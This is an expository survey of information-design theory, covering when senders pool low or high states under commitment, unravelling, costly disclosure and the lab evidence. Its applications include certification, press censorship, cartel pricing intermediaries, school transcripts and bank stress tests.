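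Let P(m) be the probability that the pivotal voter's standard is at most m, and let p be its density. The designer's payoff curve and its curvature are

V(m) = (m − φ)P(m) and V″(m) = (m − φ)p′(m) + 2p(m).

In a large electorate, the pivotal voter's standard is almost certain to be close to some value r*, so p has a narrow peak there. Away from the peak, the first term of V″ dominates. It is positive if m lies between φ and r*, and negative outside that range. V is therefore concave at the bottom, convex in the middle and concave at the top, wherever the designer's standard lies relative to the voter's.

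Overlapping pools are not needed here, although V has the shape that can require them. V is nearly flat at low values of m, where the reform almost never passes, and has a slope close to 1 at high values, where it almost always passes. The upper tangent is therefore steeper than the lower one, as the bounding function requires. Sun and colleagues prove that in large enough elections, the designer's unique best policy reveals a middle interval and pools the states on each side of it.

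Conflict arises only in states between the two standards, φ and r*. Suppose ω is uniform on [0, 1], φ is 0.3 and r* is 0.6. In the limit of a very large electorate, the designer can pool all states above 0.3. The pool averages 0.65, so the reform passes exactly when she wants it to. If r* is 0.7 instead, she has to raise the cutoff to 0.4 and give up the reform in states between 0.3 and 0.4, where she would have liked it.

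The theorem also covers designers who care about voters' welfare, under a single-crossing condition. As the pivotal voter's standard rises, the designer's expected standard may cross it at most once, and only from above. A self-interested designer always meets this condition because her standard is constant. A designer who maximises total welfare uses the average voter's standard, which she has to infer from the pivotal voter's. She meets the condition under a mild assumption about the distribution of standards.

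With several designers, there is a least informative equilibrium. Sun and colleagues show that, under a weak regularity condition, it again reveals one interval, the smallest that contains every interval the designers would reveal on their own. Two media outlets with opposite aims can force full disclosure. This is generally not best for voters as a group, because the pivotal voter's standard then decides the outcome even when the average voter's standard is different.

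## Does a threshold appear when the sender cannot commit?

A sender who cannot commit to staying silent may end up revealing every state. In the worked example with V(m) = ½ + 4(m − ½)³ and a uniform state, a committed sender pools all states below 0.75. Their average is 0.375, and the receiver accepts the common message with probability 0.492. If the state is 0.7, the sender would rather prove it, which raises the probability of acceptance to 0.532.

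Suppose the sender cannot commit to the rule. After she sees the state, she can prove what it is or stay silent, but she cannot lie.

### How the pool unravels

With the simplest payoff, V(m) = m, the receiver pays the sender whatever he expects the state to be. If she never spoke, silence would be worth 0.5, so she would speak in every state above 0.5. Silence would then come only from states below 0.5 and be worth 0.25, so she would also speak in states between 0.25 and 0.5. The value of silence would fall to 0.125, then to 0.0625, and so on. No positive threshold t can last, because silence would be worth t/2 and a sender whose state is just below t could get almost t by speaking. In equilibrium, she reveals every state above zero.

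Grossman and Milgrom each published this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. It works for any strictly increasing payoff curve, because it depends only on how the best silent state compares with the average of all the silent ones. The curvature of V, which determines what a committed sender does, has no effect without commitment. In the worked example, losing commitment lowers the probability of acceptance from 0.553 to 0.500. If the sender wants the receiver to expect a low state, as with defect rates, the lowest states leave the pool first.

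*Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) quotes George Akerlof predicting something similar for car insurance with voluntary tracking devices. Careful drivers accept the device first, premiums rise for everyone else, and drivers who still refuse may eventually find no insurer.

Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, gives fairly general conditions under which full disclosure is the only equilibrium. The conditions are that the sender can prove any true statement and always prefers a higher action, and that the receiver has diminishing marginal utility.

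### When disclosure is costly

Now suppose that proving the state costs the sender c, perhaps the price of an audit. With V(m) = m and a uniform state, she gets t − c by revealing state t and t/2 by staying silent. The two are equal at

t = 2c.

At a cost of 0.1, the sender hides all states below 0.2 and reveals the rest. If the cost is 0.5 or more, she never reveals the state.

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits this explanation of silence to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) and applies it to a sender who privately knows how old her information is. She pays to certify fresh observations and stays silent about stale ones. If the state tends to return to its average, each additional period of age matters less as an observation gets older, so any positive certification cost rules out full disclosure.

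Only some costs stop the unravelling. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure remains an equilibrium unless some sender would be better off being taken for the worst type than disclosing and bearing the cost. With a fixed fee, this is true of senders whose states are near zero. With a fee of one fifth of the state's value, it is true of no sender, since she gets 0.8t by disclosing and only t/2 by staying silent.

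The sender would do better if she could commit to never disclosing. With V(m) = m, the receiver pays 0.5 on average whatever the sender reveals, so disclosing only costs her money. Her expected loss is c(1 − 2c). At c = 0.25, she discloses half the time and loses 0.125 on average, a quarter of the state's average value.

### When the sender may know nothing

The pool also survives if silence might be innocent. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces this idea to Dye (1985) and to Jung and Kwon (1988). Suppose the sender learns the state with probability p and cannot prove that she doesn't know it. A silent sender is then either uninformed, with an expected state of ½, or informed and hiding a state below t. The expected state after silence is

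[(1 − p) · ½ + pt · t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

At the threshold, she is indifferent between silence and revealing t, so this expression must equal t. Rearranging gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

If the sender is informed with probability p = 3/4, the threshold is 1/3. A small chance that she is uninformed is enough to sustain a fairly large pool. At p = 0.99, an informed sender still hides the lowest 9 percent of states.

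In equilibrium, the receiver's estimate of the state after silence is the lowest that any threshold could produce. Adding a state to the silent group lowers the group's average if the state is below that average and raises it if the state is above. The average is therefore lowest when the state at the threshold equals it, which is also the condition for equilibrium.

### The two threshold conditions

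Write μ for the receiver's expected state after silence, and let c be the cost of disclosure, which may be zero. A sender without commitment is indifferent at the threshold if

V(t) − c = V(μ).

A sender who chooses the threshold in advance has the condition derived earlier, with the cost added:

V(t) − c = V(μ) + V′(μ)(t − μ).

The extra term is the effect of the marginal state on the other states in the pool. A sender who already knows the state is t ignores this effect, because the other states can no longer occur.

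When disclosure is costly and V is increasing, the threshold lies above the pool mean and the extra term is positive. A sender who could commit would therefore gain by pooling a few more states than she does in equilibrium.

Without commitment, there may also be several equilibria. In the worked example with a cost of 0.05, thresholds of about 0.04, 0.54 and 0.71 all satisfy the equilibrium condition. If the receiver expects the sender to stay silent in fairly good states, silence becomes attractive enough that the sender does so. A sender who could choose the threshold in advance would set it at 0.79.

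The comparison is different when disclosure is free but the sender may be uninformed. The condition V(t) = V(μ) gives t = μ for every strictly increasing V, so the equilibrium threshold depends only on the prior and p. The extra term is zero at that threshold, so the committed sender's condition also holds. However, this threshold is generally not the best one, because her payoff may level off there and then continue to rise or fall. If V is strictly convex, she would like to commit to revealing everything she knows, but without commitment she hides low states by pretending to be uninformed.

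The worked example, with its inverse S-shaped curve, goes the other way.

| Chance that the sender is informed | Threshold without commitment | Acceptance | Best committed threshold | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.75 | 0.553 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.537 | 0.70 | 0.542 |

Losing commitment lowers the sender's chance of acceptance by about five percentage points when she is always informed, but by only about half a point when she is informed 75 percent of the time. In the second case, she can hide many low states even without commitment because the receiver knows she might be uninformed.

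A bottom pool can be both optimal and an equilibrium if the sender gains nothing by revealing the better states in it. This happens in the first section's example with easy and choosy buyers, where the sender pools all states below 0.4. The easy buyers already accept the pool, and the choosy ones accept nothing below 0.5, so proving that the state is 0.35 would win no more sales.

### Replacing commitment with proof

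The same reasoning explains why a sender often needs no commitment when the receiver has only two actions. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, let the sender make any true statement about the state, including a vague one such as "quality is at least 0.4". The receiver chooses from a finite list of actions. They prove that the sender can achieve her committed payoff in equilibrium exactly when some optimal committed policy meets two requirements:

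- Each state leads to one action for certain.
- In no state does she get less than she would by proving the state.

To support such an outcome, the sender makes one statement for each action, naming all the states in which she wants that action. If she makes any other statement, the receiver assumes that the true state is the worst one for the sender among those the statement allows, so she gains nothing by deviating.

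With a continuous state and two actions, some optimal policy always meets both requirements. Suppose the receiver accepts when expected quality is at least 0.7, and the sender says "at least 0.4" whenever that is true. She cannot say it when quality is 0.3, and she has no reason to be more precise when quality is 0.9, since he accepts anyway. If the state is defect rate rather than quality, this policy pools the low states, and the sender will follow it even if she cannot commit.

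Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor fails the first requirement because his best policy incriminates only some innocent defendants. Once he knows a defendant is innocent, he always prefers the message that leads to conviction. Titova and Zhang show that when there are two actions, the losses from lacking commitment and from a ban on randomising both shrink to zero as each state becomes less likely.

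A third action can make commitment valuable again. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) considers a buyer who buys a product if its expected quality is at least ½ and adds an extra if its expected quality is at least ¾. Quality is uniformly distributed. The seller earns 1 if the buyer takes both and a smaller amount if the buyer takes only the product.

If that smaller amount is 0.5, his best committed policy recommends the product alone for qualities between 5/16 and 11/16. No seller in this range could sell the bundle by proving his quality, so the policy is also an equilibrium. If the amount is 0.6, the range under the best committed policy is wider, from 11/64 to 53/64. Sellers with qualities between ¾ and 53/64 would rather prove their quality and sell the bundle, so the best equilibrium cuts the range off at ¾. This lowers the expected profit from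 0.6125 to about 0.609.

These results describe the sender's best equilibrium, but the players may not reach it. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium of the same games, and Shishkin and colleagues point out that every payoff between the two is also possible. A receiver who insists on precise evidence can therefore prevent the sender from pooling the low states.

The answer depends largely on whether the sender would gain by proving the state. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies settings where the sender never would, because the sender does at least as well under any other belief as under full revelation. In these settings, almost every combination of payoffs that is possible with commitment is also possible in an equilibrium without it.

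*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) applies a similar test to each belief that the best committed policy produces. A belief is credible only if the sender could not gain by disclosing more. When her payoff is monotone, she can achieve her committed payoff for every distribution of her private type if and only if all these beliefs are credible. The belief after a bottom pool fails the test when V is strictly increasing, because a sender who sees one of the best states in the pool would gain by revealing it.

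### When the receiver can check only the frequencies

Sometimes the receiver cannot verify individual messages but can see how often the sender uses each one. Universities, for example, publish the overall distribution of their grades. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a policy credible if the sender cannot gain by reassigning messages to states without changing how often each message is sent.

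If the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, every policy passes this test. Reassigning the messages changes which states get which action, but not how often the receiver takes each action. Bottom pooling is therefore credible in the basic model. Suppose a sender hides the lowest 75 percent of products. If she starts calling some bad products excellent, she must move equally many excellent products into the pool to keep the share of excellent ratings unchanged, so she gains nothing.

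The result changes if the sender cares about the state itself. In Lin and Liu's example, 30 percent of a dealer's used cars are good. The dealer gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one. Buyers will buy only if a car has at least an even chance of being good. With commitment, the dealer gives a passing rating to all the good cars and three sevenths of the bad ones, for an expected payoff of 1.2. But she could secretly fail all the good cars and pass an equal number of additional bad ones. The pass rate would still be 60 percent, and her payoff would rise to 1.5 if buyers still trusted the rating. Buyers anticipate this, so the dealer can't sell any cars under a credible policy.

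A school with the same proportions of good and bad students can credibly use the same policy if it gains more from placing a good student than a bad one, because any such exchange would hurt it. Lin and Liu extend this to all monotone policies, including bottom pooling, when the sender's gain from a higher action is larger in better states.

### Laboratory evidence

In experiments, unravelling usually stops too early. In a simple game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders who could reveal or withhold private information revealed good news and hid bad news. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, so those who stayed silent were mostly responding to how receivers actually behaved.

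Receivers who ignore the reason for silence can sustain a pool of low states even when there is no disclosure cost and the sender is certain to know the state. Suppose the state is uniform between 0 and 1, and a share α of receivers respond to silence by expecting a state of ½, while the others reason correctly. If the sender's payoff is the average of the receivers' expectations, the sender hides states below α/(1 + α). With a quarter of receivers naive, this is the lowest fifth of states.

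But naive receivers are only part of the explanation. In the experiments by Benndorf and colleagues, participants play workers, and a formula sets their wages in place of employers. A worker who reveals her productivity earns that amount minus a fee. A worker who conceals it earns the average productivity of everyone who conceals. In an earlier study with this game, just over 50 percent of workers revealed, compared with a prediction of 83.3 percent, even though there were no employers to misjudge silence.

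Benndorf and colleagues suspected that workers with low productivity failed to anticipate that better workers would reveal. In their 2025 experiment, they varied the fee and gave some groups five minutes to see each other's current choices and change their own. With visible choices and a low fee, the revelation rate reached 95 percent. This suggests that some of the bottom pools in earlier experiments came from failures of reasoning and would shrink if people could see the better types reveal.

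The amount of evidence senders have also affects what they disclose. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) gave senders noisy signals about the state and let them show at most one or three. Senders had either exactly as many signals as they could show, or 10, or 50. They often concealed bad signals when they could show everything. With more signals than they could show, they rarely showed fewer than the limit, because they could usually find enough good ones. Receivers became more sceptical as the number of available signals grew, but remained too optimistic about missing and selected evidence.

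Silence about bad news is therefore most likely when the sender has little evidence to choose from. When she has plenty, a rule that forces her to show a fixed number of signals achieves little. Some participants showed good signals when the state was high but held them back when it was low, apparently because they disliked deceiving the receiver. Their silence was informative, so forcing them to speak could reduce what receivers learned.

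*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports an experiment on commitment. The 2019 working paper describes the design. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 if the guess is red. The sender first announces a disclosure rule. She then sees the ball and can secretly revise the rule, but the revision takes effect only some of the time. In half of the treatments she can only prove the colour or stay silent, while in the others she can say anything. The participants were 384 New York University students, who each played 25 rounds.

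With full commitment and verifiable messages, the sender should always stay silent when the ball is red and reveal blue only half the time. Red and blue are then equally likely when she is silent, which is just enough to make the receiver guess red. Without commitment, she would reveal every red ball, and the receiver would infer from silence that the ball is blue.

The table shows how informative the senders' messages were in the last ten rounds, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make.

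| Chance that the announced rule applies | Verifiable, predicted | Verifiable, observed | Unverifiable, predicted | Unverifiable, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

As predicted, commitment made verifiable messages less informative and unverifiable ones more informative. But with verifiable messages, senders used commitment much less than they should have. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders choose their announced rule as if they could still change it after seeing the ball.

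Bottom pooling requires the same kind of restraint. In the worked example, the sender has to promise not to reveal states between 0.375 and 0.75, even though she would want to reveal any of them once it occurred. If real senders resemble these students, those with verifiable evidence will reveal more than is optimal in theory, even when they can commit.

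## In which applications is the bottom hidden, and in which the top?

Most applications concern senders that can plausibly commit to a rule, such as certifiers, governments and schools. Certifiers have a strong reason to hide the bottom of the scale, even when the value of information alone would favour full disclosure. In most models of censorship and collusion, the sender hides the top.

### Labels that people have to earn

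In *Labels*, the state is an applicant's quality. An institution decides which differences in quality to certify, and applicants then exert effort to get better labels. Effort doesn't improve quality, but it separates good applicants from bad ones because it is easier for the good ones. The institution maximises the value of the information to a receiver, such as an employer, minus the applicants' total disutility from effort.

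Take the boundary between two labels, and let Δ be the difference in reward between them. To stop applicants below the boundary from taking the better label, the institution has to demand extra effort for it, enough to cost the applicant at the boundary exactly Δ. Everyone above the boundary then has to make the same extra effort. If a share q of applicants lies below the boundary, the total cost is

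Δ · L(q).

L(q) is the "mimicry pressure" at the boundary. It equals the total cost of one unit of effort from each applicant above the boundary, divided by the cost of one unit to the applicant at the boundary. L(q) falls to zero when the boundary reaches the top of the scale, because no applicants remain above it.

An example shows what this implies. Suppose quality is uniform on [0, 1], an applicant's reward is the posterior mean m, and the receiver's value is km². Suppose also that effort costs everyone almost the same. In the limit of equal costs, L(q) = 1 − q, and all applicants must end up with the same net reward, because anyone could copy anyone else at the same cost. Applicants with the lowest label make no effort, so this net reward is the mean quality behind the lowest label. Rewards average ½, and effort uses up the rest:

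total cost of effort = ½ − mean quality behind the lowest label.

If the institution pools all qualities below c and certifies the rest exactly, the lowest label has mean c/2. Welfare is then

k/3 − kc³/12 − (1 − c)/2,

which is highest at c = √(2/k). The threshold is ½ at k = 8. If k is 2 or less, the institution does best to issue no labels at all.

| Scheme, with k = 8 | Receiver's value | Cost of effort | Welfare |
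|---|---|---|---|
| Certify every quality | 2.67 | 0.50 | 2.17 |
| Pool below ½, certify the rest | 2.58 | 0.25 | 2.33 |
| Pass/fail with its cutoff at ½ | 2.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Certify below ½, pool the rest | 2.58 | 0.50 | 2.08 |
| No labels | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Because the receiver's value is convex, an institution would certify everything if labels required no effort. It pools low-quality applicants only to save effort. Starting from full certification, pooling qualities from 0 to ε raises the mean of the lowest label by ε/2 and saves that much effort. The receiver loses only kε³/12, because few applicants are in the pool and their qualities are nearly equal. At k = 8 and ε = 0.1, the saving is 0.05 and the loss is less than 0.001. Pooling the top tenth of applicants would cause the receiver the same loss but save no effort, because it doesn't change the lowest label.

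More generally, *Labels* proves that a small enough bottom pool beats full certification whenever payoffs are smooth and rewards rise with quality at the bottom of the scale. The saving is proportional to ε, and the loss is at most proportional to ε³. At the top, any saving is also of higher order, so the curvature of the payoffs decides whether pooling helps. The result for the bottom pool still holds if the receiver cares about more than the mean, provided his payoff changes continuously with his beliefs near the lowest quality. It also holds if several candidates compete for a single prize.

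Bottom pooling may not be the best scheme overall, even though a small bottom pool is an improvement. It is the best if mimicry pressure is convex in q, the receiver's value is convex in m, and the reward is linear or concave in m, because splitting any pool other than the lowest then never reduces welfare. With equal effort costs, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the receiver's value is at least as convex as the reward. If the reward is strictly more convex, so that the prizes at the top grow faster than the value of the information, the institution should issue no labels. Between these cases, the best scheme may have several broad categories. *Labels* shows that the number of categories is finite if splitting any sufficiently short interval reduces welfare.

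An institution could run the best scheme in the example by offering a free default label and a certified track. The default label is worth 0.25 and the lowest certified quality is worth 0.5, so entering the track must take effort equal to the difference, 0.25. This resembles Verrecchia's model of costly disclosure, except that the institution chooses how much effort to require, whereas Verrecchia takes the disclosure cost as given.

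### Certificates that change who applies and what they make

In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* (2018), a certifier wants the public to learn as much as possible, but certification is voluntary and costly for applicants. If the certifier publishes exact scores, people of middling quality don't apply because their scores would not justify the cost. Coarser grades let them share a label with better applicants, so more of them apply. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that the gain from extra participation exceeds the loss of detail at the margin. The best scheme is either pass/fail or an "honors" scheme, which gives ordinary passes one common grade and reports exact scores at the top.

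Suppose that quality is uniform, a certificate costs 0.4 and an applicant's reward is again the posterior mean. With exact scores, the formula t = 2c from the previous section implies that only people with quality above 0.8 apply. The public then can't explain 51 percent of the variance in quality. Pass/fail certification with a standard of 0.5 reduces that share to 25 percent. A pass is worth 0.5 more than no certificate, so everyone who can pass applies. An honors scheme with a pass mark of 0.4 and exact scores above 0.8 reduces the share to 13 percent. Its two pools are people without a certificate and people with an ordinary pass.

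Both of these models take quality as given. In *Optimal quality certification*, Zapechelnyuk (2020) studies moral hazard, where the certification rule also affects how much quality producers supply. Simple rules, quality assurance and pass/fail, are again optimal. Zapechelnyuk solves this as a delegation problem, in which one party limits the options another may choose from. If all qualities between two cutoffs get the same label, a producer who aims for that label has no reason to exceed the lower cutoff, so the rule in effect removes the qualities in between. Under moral hazard, pass/fail certification can therefore stop differences among good producers from arising, whereas in *Labels* it hides differences that already exist among good applicants.

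### Censoring the press

Kolotilin and colleagues apply their theorem on top pooling to a government that controls the media. The state is the government's quality, ω. Each citizen has a standard r and supports the government if expected quality is at least r. As in the earlier example with two outlets, each outlet endorses the government if ω is at least the outlet's own standard and criticises it otherwise. There is an outlet for every standard between 0 and 1, so citizens would learn ω exactly from a free press.

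The government can ban outlets before anyone knows ω, but it can't edit the news. Banning the most critical outlets, those with standards above some cutoff, is top pooling. Citizens still learn ω exactly when it is below the cutoff, but when it is above, all remaining outlets endorse the government, and citizens learn only that ω is above the cutoff.

When a government ignores citizens' welfare, its payoff curve is V(m) = B(G(m)), where G(m) is the share of citizens with standards of at most m and B is the government's benefit from a given share of support. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that top pooling is optimal if the density of standards and the slope of B are both log-concave. The slope of B has a single peak, for example, when the government mainly wants to reach a majority. If the benefit is proportional to support and the government also gives some weight to citizens' welfare, a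 log-concave density of standards is enough, as before.

A more popular government censors more, by the earlier result on payoff curves that shift to the left. For example, if quality is uniformly distributed and nearly all citizens' standards fall from about 0.7 to about 0.6, the cutoff for banning outlets falls from about 0.4 to about 0.2.

Top pooling is the best of all disclosure policies here, so the government would gain nothing by founding its own outlets or adding noise to the news. It also doesn't matter whether citizens follow every outlet or only one, because only one permitted outlet can affect a given citizen's decision. Kolotilin and colleagues leave open what happens when censorship is costly, or when citizens stop following news that contains too little information.

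*On Monotone Persuasion* extends the result to a press with only a few outlets. Suppose there are two outlets, with standards of 1/3 and 2/3, and quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the government bans the stricter outlet, it gains the support of citizens with standards between 1/2 and 2/3 when quality is in the middle third, but loses the support of citizens with standards between 2/3 and 5/6 when quality is in the top third. The two cases are equally likely, so the ban helps the government if the first group is larger. If the distribution of standards has a single peak, the government bans either the strictest outlets or none.

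The theorem on two-peaked payoffs implies that in a polarised society the government may ban friendly outlets as well and permit one moderate outlet or none. For example, suppose quality is uniform, 60 percent of citizens have a standard of 0.3, and 40 percent have a standard of 0.7.

| Permitted outlets | Average support |
|---|---|
| All | 54% |
| Those with standards up to 0.4 | 66% |
| One with a standard of 0.6 | 76% |
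| Two, with standards of 0.3 and 0.6 | 58% |
| None | 60% |

With a single outlet at 0.6, the first group supports the government even when the outlet criticises it, because the average quality below 0.6 is 0.3. If the government also permits a friendlier outlet at 0.3, it loses the first group's support whenever that outlet criticises it. The government could raise support to 80 percent by forcing the outlet at 0.6 to endorse it one time in six, regardless of the government's quality, but it can't do this just by banning outlets.

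### A cartel that hides booms

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, study an intermediary that advises firms on prices, as some pricing software does. The firms sell identical products and compete repeatedly. The state is market demand, s, which changes from period to period. Only the intermediary observes s, and it publicly discloses information about s to maximise the firms' joint profit.

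Each firm can cheat by slightly undercutting the agreed price, which wins it the whole market once and ends the collusion. If n firms share a profit of Π in the current period and expect an average joint profit of R in later ones, nobody cheats as long as

Π ≤ δR / [(1 − δ)(n − 1)],

where δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. The most they can earn when expected demand is m is therefore the monopoly profit or this cap, whichever is lower. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that profit at any given price is linear in demand. Monopoly profit is then convex in m because the firms can adapt their price to what they know. The payoff curve is convex up to the cap and flat above it, so top pooling is optimal. The intermediary reveals low demand exactly and reports high demand only as "high", with the threshold set so that the pool mean lies at the corner where the cap begins to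 bind. The cap depends on future profit, which in turn depends on the disclosure policy, so one has to solve for both together.

Without an intermediary to hide information, a cartel has to cut its prices in booms, when cheating is most tempting. Rotemberg and Saloner described these price wars in 1986. Hiding the boom makes the price cuts unnecessary. Suppose two firms with δ = 0.55 and no costs sell s − p units at price p, where s is uniform between 1 and 2. The threshold is then about 1.36, and the pooled states above it have a mean of about 1.68.

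| Disclosure | Average joint profit | Price at s = 1.2 | Price at s = 1.5 | Price at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.504 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| None | 0.563 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Pool above 1.36 | 0.578 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Single monopolist who knows s | 0.583 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

At s = 1.5, the cartel charges more than a monopolist who knew the state would. It gives up some profit there to support a higher price in stronger booms. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the price is at least as high as under full disclosure in every demand state, so the intermediary's discretion harms consumers. They also suggest that investigators could look for prices that vary at low levels and otherwise stay fixed at one distinctly higher level, as a sign of such collusion.

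If the unknown state is the firms' common cost, the intermediary instead pools low costs and reveals high ones, because low costs make the market more profitable and cheating more tempting.

A more accurate intermediary raises the cartel's profits, but its effect on consumers depends on what it predicts. When demand is linear, as in the example, better information about demand lowers consumer surplus, while better information about costs raises it. If demand tends to persist, the intermediary reveals more after a weak period, because pessimistic firms have less reason to cheat. In the linear case, a regulator who could choose the disclosure policy to help consumers would have the intermediary report only whether demand is above or below a cutoff, and a "high" report would set off a price war.

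Sugaya and Wolitzky compare their model with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords and which the US Department of Justice sued in August 2024. RealPage withholds detailed market data from its clients and makes its recommendations awkward to reject. A study by Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords who used the software charged much less than others during the financial crisis and slightly more in other years, which fits flexible prices in slumps and rigid ones in booms. This evidence is only suggestive. RealPage says it withholds data because of antitrust risk, and nothing shows directly that it does so to prevent undercutting. Its clients also hold only about a tenth of the US apartment rental market, although they are a majority in some local segments. Apartments also differ from one another, and when Sugaya and Wolitzky allow for different products with linear demand,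 the profit curve becomes convex throughout and full disclosure is optimal. With identical products and limited capacity, the intermediary may pool either the low states or the high ones.

### Algorithms that learn to set prices

The firms in that model understand the disclosure policy and work out when cheating is profitable. Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, replace them with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. Two algorithms, each with a one-period memory, choose among 11 prices. Demand is low or high with equal probability, and the intermediary reveals it fully, partly or not at all. Partial disclosure is the two-state version of top pooling, in which the intermediary always reports high demand as high and sometimes reports low demand as high too. Wang and Ye ran 1,000 simulations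 for each setting.

In the simulations, top pooling with the best of the probabilities tested earned more than full disclosure at every discount factor δ. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory would also suggest an advantage for top pooling, but in theory it should disappear when δ is high enough for the firms to sustain monopoly prices in booms.

The comparison between full disclosure and no disclosure contradicts the theory more directly. Wang and Ye's formulas predict that impatient firms earn more without information, because information would tempt them to cheat in booms, and that firms with δ above about 0.59 earn more with it. The algorithms instead earned more with information when δ was low and more without it when δ was high. Also contrary to the theory, the best amount of pooling rose with δ when δ was high. The reversal between full and no disclosure also appeared when the products were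 not identical.

Wang and Ye conclude that a ban on sharing market data could strengthen collusion between patient algorithms. Their simulations don't explain the reversal, and their algorithms are very simple, so the result is weak evidence about any particular pricing software. But it shows that a disclosure policy designed for firms that reason about incentives can have different effects on firms that learn from experience.

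### School transcripts

Schools often hide differences between students. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2010), in *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets*, report that nearly 40 percent of US high schools did not disclose class rank to colleges, and that Stanford's business school let students decide whether to show employers their grades. In their model, the state is a student's ability. Each school chooses a transcript policy to get its students the best jobs on average, and employers rank all students by expected ability.

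The payoff curve shows how desirable a job a student with a given expected ability can get. Its shape depends on the supply of students and jobs, and therefore on what other schools disclose. Suppose job desirability is uniform from 0 to 100. Half the schools are average, with abilities uniform from 0 to 100, and the other half are weak, with abilities uniform from 0 to 50. If every school reveals everything, the curve has a slope of 3/2 up to an ability of 50 and ½ after that. The slope is steeper below 50 because more students have abilities in that range, so a small gain in expected ability moves a student past more rivals.

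This curve is concave, which favours pooling. Students at an average school that reveals all its grades get jobs with a mean desirability of 62.5. If that school alone hides all its grades, employers expect each of its students to have an ability of 50, and every student gets a job of desirability 75.

That policy stops working once every average school adopts it. Half of all students would then be tied at an expected ability of 50, with nobody above them. A school that revealed only its weakest 1 percent would raise the expected ability of the rest to 50.5, which would put them ahead of everyone else and get them the best jobs. A single pool therefore can't be an equilibrium for these schools.

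In the equilibrium that Ostrovsky and Schwarz describe, weak schools reveal everything, and average schools blur their grades just enough to spread expected abilities evenly across the market, from 0 to 75. Two thirds of an average school's students have expected abilities between 50 and 75. This makes the payoff curve a straight line up to 75, so no school can gain by revealing or hiding more. One school could do equally well with a single threshold, for example by revealing abilities below 50 and pooling those above. But if every average school did this, their pooled students would again be tied, at 75. Compared with full disclosure, the equilibrium raises average schools' mean placement from 62.5 to about 66.7 and lowers weak schools' from 37.5 to about 33.3.

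Schools do not always gain by hiding grades. If student abilities at the other half of the schools are instead uniform from 50 to 100, good students are plentiful and the payoff curve is convex, so full disclosure is an equilibrium. Ostrovsky and Schwarz also show that essentially every equilibrium discloses the same amount of information. If schools disclosed more than this, some students and employers would agree on jobs before the final grades came out.

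### Bank stress tests

A bank regulator who publishes test results faces a similar choice, where the state is a bank's financial strength. Goldstein and Leitner studied this problem in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018). Kolotilin and colleagues list it among the applications where threshold policies appear, but they also class it as nonlinear, meaning that the posterior mean alone does not determine payoffs. *On Monotone Persuasion* cites Goldstein and Leitner's paper to explain why a regulator may be limited to the monotone policies described earlier.

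A small example shows why a regulator might want a test that gives a weaker bank a better result than a stronger one. Suppose a bank's strength is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.8 with equal probability, and investors keep lending to it if they expect a strength of at least 0.5. If the regulator valued every rescue equally, she would use top pooling with a randomised threshold, pooling the strong bank with the bank of strength 0.3 and, one time in three, with the weakest bank as well.

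Now suppose that the collapse of the weakest bank would do four times as much damage as the collapse of the middle one. The strongest and weakest banks have an average strength of exactly 0.5, so the regulator can pass both, but she cannot then pass the middle bank as well. Passing these two prevents 4 units of damage, compared with 2.33 for the randomised threshold and 1 for the best threshold without randomising. Her best test therefore passes a bank of strength 0.2 and fails one of strength 0.3. If the law or public opinion rules that out, she has to let the weakest bank collapse at least some of the time.
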